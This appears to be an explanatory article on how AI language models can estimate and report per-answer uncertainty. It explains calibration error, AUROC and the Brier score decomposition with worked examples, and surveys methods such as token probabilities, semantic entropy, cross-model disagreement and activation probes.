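# How AI systems can tell users which answers are much less certain than others

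## What a single calibration figure leaves out

Uncertainty estimation for AI systems means estimating how likely each answer is to be wrong and telling the user. Most of these systems are large language models, which generate text and which people consult for facts, advice and forecasts. Developers usually report how often a system is right, and sometimes how well its stated probabilities match its record. Both figures are averages over many answers, but a user acts on one answer at a time.

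Suppose a user asks an assistant what the capital of Australia is, what year a minor bridge in Portugal opened, and whether the central bank will cut interest rates before June. Thousands of texts name the capital, perhaps two mention the bridge, and none records what the bank will do. The assistant answers all three questions fluently and in the same confident tone, so the user cannot tell from the answers that they need to check the bridge's opening year but not the capital.

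Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage may not help much. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence score between 90 and 100. In one condition, 123 answers fell in that range, with a mean score of 98.5, and about 83% were right. The exact error rate depends on the grading rules, but the bunching of scores doesn't. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) covers an older set of models, which gave their preferred option an average confidence of 88% and adjusted too little when the questions got harder. The bunching varies between models, though. In the same paper, the stated confidence of five reasoning models correlated at 0.94 with their actual chance of being right, compared with 0.48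 for the other models.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A system's confidence is the probability it gives that its answer is correct. Let $p_i$ be its confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% are right. A reliability diagram shows this as a plot of the share of right answers against confidence, and a calibrated system lies on the diagonal. The usual summary in one number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, an evaluator sorts $N$ answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

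$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|a_k - c_k|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of answers in group $k$, $a_k$ the share of them that are right, and $c_k$ their average confidence. An ECE of zero is perfect. ECE depends somewhat on the choice of groups, so two published ECEs are comparable only if both evaluators grouped answers the same way.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which has a simpler meaning than its name. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

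$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{W + T/2}{R \times F}$$

$R$ and $F$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, $W$ is the number of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, and $T$ is the number of pairs in which the two confidences are tied. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ordering. AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ordered, so halving every confidence would ruin the calibration of a well-calibrated system without changing its AUROC.

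The Brier score responds to both properties. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for forecasts of rain at the US Weather Bureau. In its common modern form it is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice as large.) The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they truly believe, so it can also serve as a training reward. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, as *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* points out for calibration errors in general. A system can reach a perfect ECE by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, whatever other information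 it has.

### Two assistants that are right equally often

Two hypothetical assistants answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 70 right. Assistant A states 70% confidence in every answer. Assistant B states 95% confidence in 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 32.5% in the other 40, of which 13 are right.

Systems A and B both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of exactly zero. A gives all its answers 70% confidence, and 70% of them are correct. B's answers fall into two groups. It gives 60 answers 95% confidence and gets 57 of them right, and it gives the other 40 answers 32.5% confidence and gets 13 right.

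A's Brier score is 0.21 and B's is 0.116. For A, each of the 70 right answers contributes 0.3² and each of the 30 wrong ones contributes 0.7², for a total of 21 over 100 answers. For B, the high group contributes 57 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95² = 2.85 and the low group contributes 13 × 0.675² + 27 × 0.325² = 8.775, for a total of 11.625 over 100 answers.

The AUROCs can be computed by pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones, which makes 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. For A, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. For B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 57 × 27 = 1,539 pairs, and 57 × 3 + 13 × 27 = 522 pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 1,800 out of 2,100, or 0.86.

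A user with time to check 40 answers from B could check the 40 low-confidence ones, which contain 27 of the 30 errors. With A, the user would have no basis for choosing, and 40 answers picked at random would contain 12 errors on average.

### Where the difference sits

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into parts that locate such a difference. The derivation takes a few lines of algebra. Group the answers so that everything in group $k$ has the same confidence $c_k$, and write each error as a sum of two pieces:

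$$y_i - c_k = (y_i - a_k) + (a_k - c_k)$$

Square this and add it up over the group. The cross term vanishes, because $a_k$ is the average of the $y_i$ in the group and deviations from an average sum to zero. The squares of the first piece add up to $n_k a_k(1-a_k)$, since the group has $n_k a_k$ right answers that contribute $(1-a_k)^2$ each and $n_k(1-a_k)$ wrong answers that contribute $a_k^2$ each. Over all groups, then:

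$$B = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - c_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,a_k(1-a_k)$$

Now apply the same identity to an imaginary system that gives the overall accuracy $\bar{a}$ as its confidence on every answer. Its Brier score is $\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})$, so:

$$\bar{a}(1-\bar{a}) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar{a})^2 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,a_k(1-a_k)$$

Both equations end in the same sum. Solving the second for it and substituting into the first gives Murphy's split:

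$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - c_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{base uncertainty}}$$

The reliability term is a calibration error with squared gaps, and despite its name, smaller is better. Resolution rewards sorting answers into groups with different accuracy, and it is subtracted from the score. Base uncertainty depends only on how often the system is right.

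The two assistants' Brier scores differ only because of resolution. Both have a reliability of zero and a base uncertainty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A's resolution is zero because its only group has the average accuracy, so its score is 0.21. B's resolution is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.70)² + 0.4 × (0.325 − 0.70)² = 0.094, so its score is 0.21 − 0.094 = 0.116.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
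| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.094 |
| Base uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.116 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.86 |

Real systems produce many distinct confidences, so an evaluator has to put them in bins and use the bin averages for $c_k$. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains that the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score because they describe the averaged forecasts rather than the original ones. Siegert instead computes the terms as differences between scores. Reliability is the Brier score of the original forecasts minus that of a recalibrated version, and resolution is the score of the constant forecast $\bar{a}$ minus that of the recalibrated version.

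### Why ECE does not register it

Each term in the ECE formula compares a group's confidence with that group's accuracy, and no term compares one group with another. A system that puts all its answers in one group, with a confidence equal to the group's accuracy, therefore has an ECE of zero. It can't improve that score by finding that some answers in the group are more reliable than others. Brier warned in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities does not establish how useful forecasts are, and that one also has to know how often the forecaster uses the extreme categories.

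That second quantity is called spread. It measures how much stated confidence varies from one answer to the next, and A has none. Spread is misleading unless it follows real differences in reliability. Suppose an assistant tossed a coin to decide which half of its answers got 95% confidence and which got 45%. It would have plenty of spread, but if both halves were 70% accurate, its resolution would still be zero and its Brier score would be 0.27, worse than A's.

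Fairly often, real confidence signals have a low expected calibration error (ECE) but separate right answers from wrong ones poorly. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested small open models from the Qwen2.5 family on 842 questions, comparing the models' stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. After rescaling, stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070) because it stayed near the models' 28% accuracy on these questions. An evaluator choosing by ECE would therefore have picked stated confidence, even though it had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147).

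Optimising for calibration error can make a model's predictions worse. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined a recalibration method for image classifiers that Gupta and Ramdas had recommended because it did well on calibration error. The method replaces each class probability with the observed frequency in its bin, and does not make the resulting probabilities for an image sum to one. On a benchmark with 100 image classes, averaged over seven classifiers, it cut the calibration term of the Brier score to less than a tenth of its original value. But the discrimination term fell by more than four fifths, the Brier score more than doubled, and accuracy dropped from 77.5% to 48.3%. A smoother method in the same comparison, which keeps the probabilities distinct, improved calibration a little without reducing discrimination.

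A model can also be badly calibrated and still rank its answers usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to resolve, and then attempt them. On the 87 that survived an audit, its mean confidence was 62%, but it solved only nine. Its ECE was 0.513 and its Brier score 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every problem 50%. Yet its AUROC was 0.714, though this is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70, so the ranking would have helped a mathematician decide where to use computing time. Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, calculated from the published confidence bands, gives a reliability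 term of about 0.27, a resolution of about 0.01 and a base uncertainty of about 0.09. Most of the Brier score therefore comes from miscalibration, which rescaling could in principle remove.

Neither resolution nor AUROC is enough alone. Resolution ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that a classifier whose predictions are exactly inverted has the maximum resolution, though its reliability term and AUROC both show the problem. AUROC can look respectable when hardly any of the confidence ratings carry information. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found values between 0.53 and 0.68 for models that gave the top rating almost every time, so the ranking depended on the 3–13% of answers rated lower. A user who saw the same rating on 97 answers in 100 would learn very little from it.

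### Errors that cancel in the average

Assistant A's 70% confidence can match its overall accuracy and still be wrong for each topic. Suppose the 60 answers to which B gave 95% were about geography and the other 40 about tax law, and that A gave the same answers. A's confidence is then 25 percentage points too low on geography and 37.5 points too high on tax law. Weighted by the number of questions, these errors cancel (0.6 × 25 = 0.4 × 37.5 = 15), so A's overall ECE is zero even though it is badly overconfident for someone who asks only about tax law.

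The loss from pooling such cases under one confidence is called grouping loss. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) developed a way to estimate it for modern neural networks. They stress that even when a classifier is perfectly calibrated and has the best possible accuracy, its confidence can be far from the true probability in individual cases. In the example, merging the two topics gives A a grouping loss of 0.094, equal to the resolution B gains by telling them apart.

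In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, a small and now old language model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and derived confidence from the consistency of its repeated answers. The overall calibration curve was close to the diagonal, but calibration varied by nationality. It was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. A simple precaution is to compute calibration for each group before averaging. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* does this for data from different medical centres, because pooling datasets with different disease rates lets overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

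Groups can also differ in discrimination, which recalibration does not fix. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven open models on the same multiple-choice questions in English and in 16 African languages. AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Grimbly then measured what share of the African-language questions a model could answer, most confident first, without exceeding its own English error rate. The share was 7.6%, whereas a perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 51%. Recalibrating each language separately cut ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but did not change the share, because stretching or squeezing the confidence scale does not reorder the answers.

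It is less clear why the gap exists. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched that in the African languages, the gap nearly closed, because the models' confidence is also poor at ranking hard questions in English. Their confidence may be a weaker signal in the African languages, or the questions may just be harder for them there. Either way, the system's confidence is a poor guide to which answers someone writing in Wolof should trust.

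### Two signals that look alike on a diagram

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) showed 100 photographs of food to Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model small enough to run on consumer hardware, and asked it to pick the right dish from four options. For each answer, Ferdous recorded the confidence figure the model stated when asked and an internal signal, the average probability the model had assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer.

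On undamaged photographs, the reliability diagrams of the two signals look the same. The model was right 99% of the time and both signals were high, so both lie near the diagonal. But stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.49 for detecting errors, which is about chance, because it was nearly the same for every image and so barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones. The other signal had an AUROC of 0.92.

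An accuracy of 99% on 100 images means one wrong answer, so each of these two AUROCs describes where a single mistake ranked among 99 correct answers. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a comparison of models on medical questions, treats AUROC as not estimable with fewer than five errors, and by that rule neither figure could be estimated. Ferdous reports non-overlapping bootstrap intervals for the two values, but resampling the same mistake cannot show how a second one would have ranked.

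The damaged photographs give better evidence than the headline pair of AUROCs because their results rest on more than one error. When images were shrunk to 15% of their size and enlarged again, the model made eight errors, and the AUROCs were 0.50 for stated confidence and 0.95 for internal confidence. Under strong glare it made 13 errors, and the AUROCs were 0.69 and 0.91. Internal confidence had the higher AUROC in both tests, as it did in the headline pair, but the error counts are still small and come from one model and one set of pictures.

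Ferdous also tried to correct stated confidence with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every confidence by one fitted number. The fitted value of 0.5 squares the odds, so a stated 90% (nine to one) becomes 98.8% (81 to one), almost exactly the model's accuracy on clean images. ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002, a near-perfect repair by the usual measure, but the correction gave users no new information about which answers were wrong. In severe low light, where accuracy fell to 22%, the same correction raised ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. Internal confidence was little help there either, with an AUROC of 0.62 and an interval that included chance. A confidence measure that separates right answers from wrong ones in ordinary conditions may fail to do so in the conditions where errors are most common.

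Recalibrated confidence can still be little help in deciding which answers a person should handle. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) recalibrated GPT-5-mini's confidence and used it to decide which questions to hand over to people. The combination got 69.3% right, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The gain was small partly because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and partly because the model's confidence had much the same distribution over its right and wrong answers, so it could not be used to identify those questions.

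Someone building a better system has to estimate the uncertainty of each answer separately. For a numerical forecast, the estimate is a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. The builder also has to find out whether the uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome (aleatoric uncertainty) or from missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). The next steps are to decide whether to answer plainly, hedge or decline, choose words or numbers to express the uncertainty, and check that users rely on the right answers and question the wrong ones. If the model's reports of its own uncertainty are unreliable, the builder can train it to give honest ones, and then has to test whether it has learned to tell its weak answers from its strong ones or only to sound less sure.

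## Estimating how uncertain one answer is

To show users which answers are less certain, a system needs a score for each answer that tends to be lower when the answer is wrong. Developers can get this score from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, its reply to a follow-up question, repeated sampling, its internal activations, or other models. These methods differ greatly in how much computation and access to the model they require, and they often give conflicting estimates for the same answer.

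### Signals from a single answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the sequence likelihood. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. Long answers get small products even when they are reliable, so developers often use the geometric mean per token instead, which is 0.88 here. This requires almost no computation beyond generating the answer, but the developer needs the token probabilities, and *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most interfaces to frontier models do not offer them. The number also mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. For instance, "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" split the probability between them although they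 make the same claim.

P(True) avoids the wording problem. The developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2022. It requires one short extra call and again needs token probabilities, though some developers ask for a number in the second call instead. Results depend on the model. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), P(True) improved discrimination for other models, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash it had an AUROC of 0.507, about chance, compared with 0.812 for the model's stated confidence.

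Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage requires access only to its text output. In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained a model to express its uncertainty in words, and in 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues found that asking a chat model for its confidence could work better than reading its token probabilities. By 2024 broader evaluations had found that models were systematically overconfident and that results depended heavily on the prompt.

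A model's stated confidence still depends on how the prompt is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) held the answers of Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash fixed and asked for confidence again in equivalent wordings, one of which asked for the probability of being wrong. Scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and the wording alone moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% threshold. A builder who sets a threshold therefore has to keep the prompt fixed too.

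### Semantic entropy by hand

Sampling means asking the same question several times with randomness switched on and measuring how much the answers differ. For free text, somebody first has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, puts two answers in one group if each implies the other, a judgement that a second language model can make. If $q_m$ is the share of samples with meaning $m$, the entropy is:

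$$H = -\sum_m q_m \ln q_m$$

Take the minor bridge in Portugal. Ten samples come back, of which six say it opened in 1931, three say 1934 and one says 1928. Then:

$$H = 0.6 \times 0.511 + 0.3 \times 1.204 + 0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten identical samples give $-1 \times \ln 1 = 0$ nats, and ten different answers give the maximum, $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats. This version only counts samples, so it needs only the text of the answers. The original also weights each meaning by token probabilities.

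Entropy measures how much the sampled answers to a question vary, so it is 0.90 whether the system displays 1931 or 1928. To score the displayed answer, a builder can use the share of samples that agree with it, which is 0.6 for 1931 and 0.1 for 1928, though these shares are not yet probabilities of being right.

Measuring agreement between samples has worked well in broad comparisons. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek families. Two measures based on the similarity between samples did best overall, although the ranking changed with the task.

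The drawback is that ten samples take roughly ten times as much computation as one, plus the computation needed to compare their meanings. Stopping early can reduce this. In simulations in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), a rule that stopped once the samples had reached a consensus used 20 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate for the majority answer.

Small samples also produce only a few distinct scores, which can make the method look better than it is. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), sampling with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cost four times the baseline, ranked first when the evaluators joined the points of the accuracy–rejection curve with straight lines, and fourth when they used steps. Straight lines give the method credit for thresholds between those few scores, which nobody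 can actually set.

### When all ten samples repeat the same error

Now suppose the bridge opened in 1934 and all ten samples say 1931. Entropy is zero and agreement is 100%, the same as for the capital of Australia. Sampling measures how much a model's answers vary. If training has left the wrong year in the model's weights, every sample can reproduce it, and drawing a hundred samples instead of ten would only repeat the mistake more often. (Zero is a rough reading even of the variation. A model that gives some other answer a quarter of the time will still produce ten identical ones about once in 18 attempts.)

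A model's samples often agree on a wrong answer when the question is hard. Ding analysed samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family, 50 for each question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini had about the same overall accuracy but reached that level of agreement less often, in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those.

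A smaller test of Claude models, with 48 questions and ten sampled answers per question, showed a similar pattern. On 88% of the questions, at least eight of Opus 4.7's ten answers agreed. The agreed answer was wrong on 36% of those questions, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6. Opus's 36% is only about 15 errors, and a few of the benchmark's answer keys may be wrong.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer kept the same content across orderings on only 35% of questions. Shuffling the options between samples of a multiple-choice answer helps, because otherwise a model's habit of avoiding option D looks like confidence.

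Meyer and colleagues found repeated errors on easier trivia questions too. All three extra samples repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

### Asking other models

If a model repeats its own mistake, a model trained elsewhere may not. In March 2026 MIT publicised a method built on this idea, which Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, describe in full. Let $s(r, r')$ be the similarity in meaning of two responses, from 0 to 1. Self-disagreement is one minus the average similarity among the target model's own responses. Total uncertainty is one minus the average similarity between the target's responses and those of the comparison models. The cross-model term is the difference between them:

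$$U_{\text{cross}} = U_{\text{total}} - U_{\text{self}}$$

Suppose similarity is 1 for the same year and 0 otherwise. The 6–3–1 split gives a self-disagreement of 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54, and ten identical answers give 0. If the target always answers 1931, and one of four comparison models does too while the other three never do, the average similarity across models is 0.25. Total uncertainty is then 0.75, all of it from the cross-model term. Self-disagreement cancels out when the two terms are added, so the total measures only how much the target's answers differ from the comparison models' answers.

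The method need not use more responses than ordinary sampling. Hamidieh and colleagues drew two responses from each of five small open models and compared the result with ten responses from one model. Averaged over the five models, total uncertainty had the higher AUROC on all ten tasks, with the largest gain, 0.15, on questions that require combining several documents. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hamidieh and colleagues call the two terms aleatoric and epistemic, though a model can also contradict itself because it lacks the knowledge.

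The comparison models need to be about as capable as the target and different enough from it. Hamidieh told MIT News, in *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, that the simplest choice, models from different companies, had worked best. The method does worst on tasks with many acceptable answers, such as summarising, because disagreement on those tasks does not indicate an error.

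Comparing answers from different companies' models also misses errors that the models share. On questions that gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, Ding found that they chose the same wrong option in 10 cases out of 14, compared with about 5 expected by chance. There were six questions out of 46 that gpt-4.1 and all three Claude models got wrong. Agreement across companies is better evidence than agreement within one model, but it is not independent confirmation.

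### Reading internal activations

A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right. Running it takes almost no computation, but the developer needs access to the activations and a set of graded answers to train it on. A probe can be much more accurate than stated confidence where stated confidence is poor. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.554 for stated confidence, 0.701 for the entropy of the token probabilities and 0.805 for the main probe. Probes at other layers and token positions scored between 0.619 and 0.837.

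A probe may have learned only which questions are hard. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show that confidence scores based only on difficulty can still perform well on standard metrics. The simulation assigns each question a chance of being answered correctly, with these chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, and uses that chance as the confidence in every answer to the question. The expected calibration error is about zero and the AUROC is 0.83, even though two contradictory answers to the same question get the same score.

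Real estimators come close to measuring only how difficult the question is. Xia and colleagues tested ten, including probes, token probabilities and stated confidence, on 11 models, and most estimators' scores barely changed when the meaning of the answer changed. A difficulty score can help a user decide which questions to check, but not which of two candidate answers to choose. To find out whether a probe measures only difficulty, a builder can train a second classifier on the wording of the question alone and see whether the probe does better.

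| Signal | Access needed | Cost beyond the answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None | Mixes wording with fact; weak after long reasoning |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short call | Varies between models |
| Stated percentage | Text | A few tokens | Bunches near the top; depends on the prompt |
| Sampling agreement or semantic entropy | Text | Several more answers | Repeated errors |
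| Probe | Activations and graded answers | Almost none once trained | May learn only which questions are hard |
| Cross-model disagreement | Text from several models | Answers from each model | Shared errors; many valid answers |

### Whether the signals measure the same thing

Developers often treat these signals as interchangeable measures of one underlying confidence. Ghosh and colleagues tested that assumption on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, fixing their hypotheses and pass criteria in advance. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets, three on factual recall and three on mathematics. They examined stated confidence, sampling agreement, and a probe trained to predict whether the samples would disagree.

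It asked for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering has the better expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. If all three formats measured the same belief, they would rank the questions alike. The pre-registered target was a rank correlation of at least 0.60, but the correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and in 27% of those cases the same model then chose to pass, although a model that believed it had a 90% chance of being right should have answered.

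On the 842 questions discussed earlier, the probe came between the other two signals on every measure (these ECEs use ten bins, so they differ slightly from the earlier ones):

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Assigning every answer a confidence of 28%, the average accuracy, would have given a Brier score of 0.202, where lower is better. Stated confidence lowered that score by 0.031. Sampling agreement lowered it by 0.056 but took about ten times as much computation. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set behind these figures, recalibrated stated confidence never rose above 50%, so it could hardly identify any answer as safe to rely on.

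The results did not support the other hypotheses either. Ghosh and colleagues had predicted that sampling would be the best calibrated signal and stated confidence the worst, but over the full test data the three signals' ECEs were too close to tell apart. Disagreements between stated confidence and the other signals were not consistently related to features of the question. A planned comparison of a base model with its chat-tuned version failed because the base model used essentially only two of the five labels.

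The results partly support the prediction that probes start to work at an earlier layer for recall than for mathematics. They became informative about 7% of the way through the network for recall and 28% for mathematics. But in nine of eleven recall cases, a simple classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at that depth, so the early signal may come from the question's wording.

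These are small open models from one family, and their stated confidence is about as poor as it can be. The format problem is the finding most likely to carry over to other models, since Meyer and colleagues saw a milder version in much stronger ones. The twofold advantage of sampling is less likely to carry over.

### Stated confidence in larger models

Stronger models state more useful confidence percentages, but how useful they are varies by model and subject. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured 33 models on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.79 for Opus 4.7, 0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.65 for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, it ranged from 0.54 in one subject area to 0.82 in another, but these values are rough because strong models make few errors in each area. Results look worse in mathematics, where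 *When Words Fall Short* (2026) gives average AUROCs of 0.64 for GPT-5 mini, 0.58 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.69 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, slightly better than a human tester's 0.105 (lower is better). The person answered 70.5% of the questions correctly and the model 76%. If each had given their average accuracy as their confidence in every answer, the person would have scored 0.208 and the model 0.182, so the person gained more from knowing which answers were doubtful. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, scored 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.244 it would have got by stating its average accuracy every time.

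A strong model's stated confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than agreement among its sampled answers does. On 99 trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. For DeepSeek Flash, the figures were 0.956 and 0.765. This reverses the Qwen2.5 result, for at least two plausible reasons. Three samples allow only four possible agreement scores, while ten allow eleven. Also, the errors a strong model still makes on easy trivia may be mostly fixed misconceptions, which it repeats across samples. Each model made only eight or nine errors, too few to tell which explanation is right.

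As models improve, they eventually stop making errors on small tests. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.919 for gpt-5, based on fewer than ten mistakes. gpt-5.5 made no mistakes, so its AUROC could not be computed.

### Confidence or commitment

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether a model's stated confidence, such as 90%, mostly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer rather than how likely the answer is to be right. Eight models first answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate second step, each model saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a fictitious user or to reply that it did not know. The models had no warning of this second step when they gave their ratings.

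Kumaran then computed two AUROCs for the same rating, one for predicting the later decision and one for predicting correctness. Across all conditions, stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. For confidence taken from token probabilities, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

That gap alone is weak evidence, because even a perfectly calibrated system could show it. If such a system abstained whenever its confidence was below 60%, its confidence would predict its abstentions perfectly but its correctness only imperfectly, since some of its 70% answers would be wrong. Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence everything it shared with the token probabilities, which were the best available indicator of correctness in the four models that did not reason first. If stated confidence were only a noisy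 estimate of correctness, the remainder should have predicted neither abstention nor correctness. It still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, while the median for correctness was 0.49.

The activations of Gemma 4 31B fit this account. Right after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, a probe could predict whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94, but could predict whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Adding a direction associated with stated confidence to the activations changed how often the model abstained. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), an earlier study of four models, also found that stated confidence was the weaker guide to correctness but independently helped predict abstention.

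The argument assumes that token probabilities are a good stand-in for evidence of correctness, but in reasoning models they are not. In those models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of seven comparisons. Stated confidence is therefore still useful, and for many closed reasoning models it is the easiest signal to obtain. But checking that the system declines when its confidence is low is not enough to validate the score, since a score can pass that test and still be a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

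### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, which makes most signals of uncertainty harder to use. A step in the middle of the chain may be uncertain even when the final token is almost certain given everything before it. Repeating the whole chain ten times takes a lot of compute.

In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this case from 347,496 reasoning traces. Six open models with 4 to 33 billion parameters produced the traces on medical, legal, financial, mathematical and general questions. The researchers trained estimators on ten datasets and tested them on six others. They left out sampling because of the computation it requires.

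| Estimator | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Probe on successive chunks of reasoning | 0.598 | 0.197 |
| Statistics of token probabilities | 0.639 | 0.178 |
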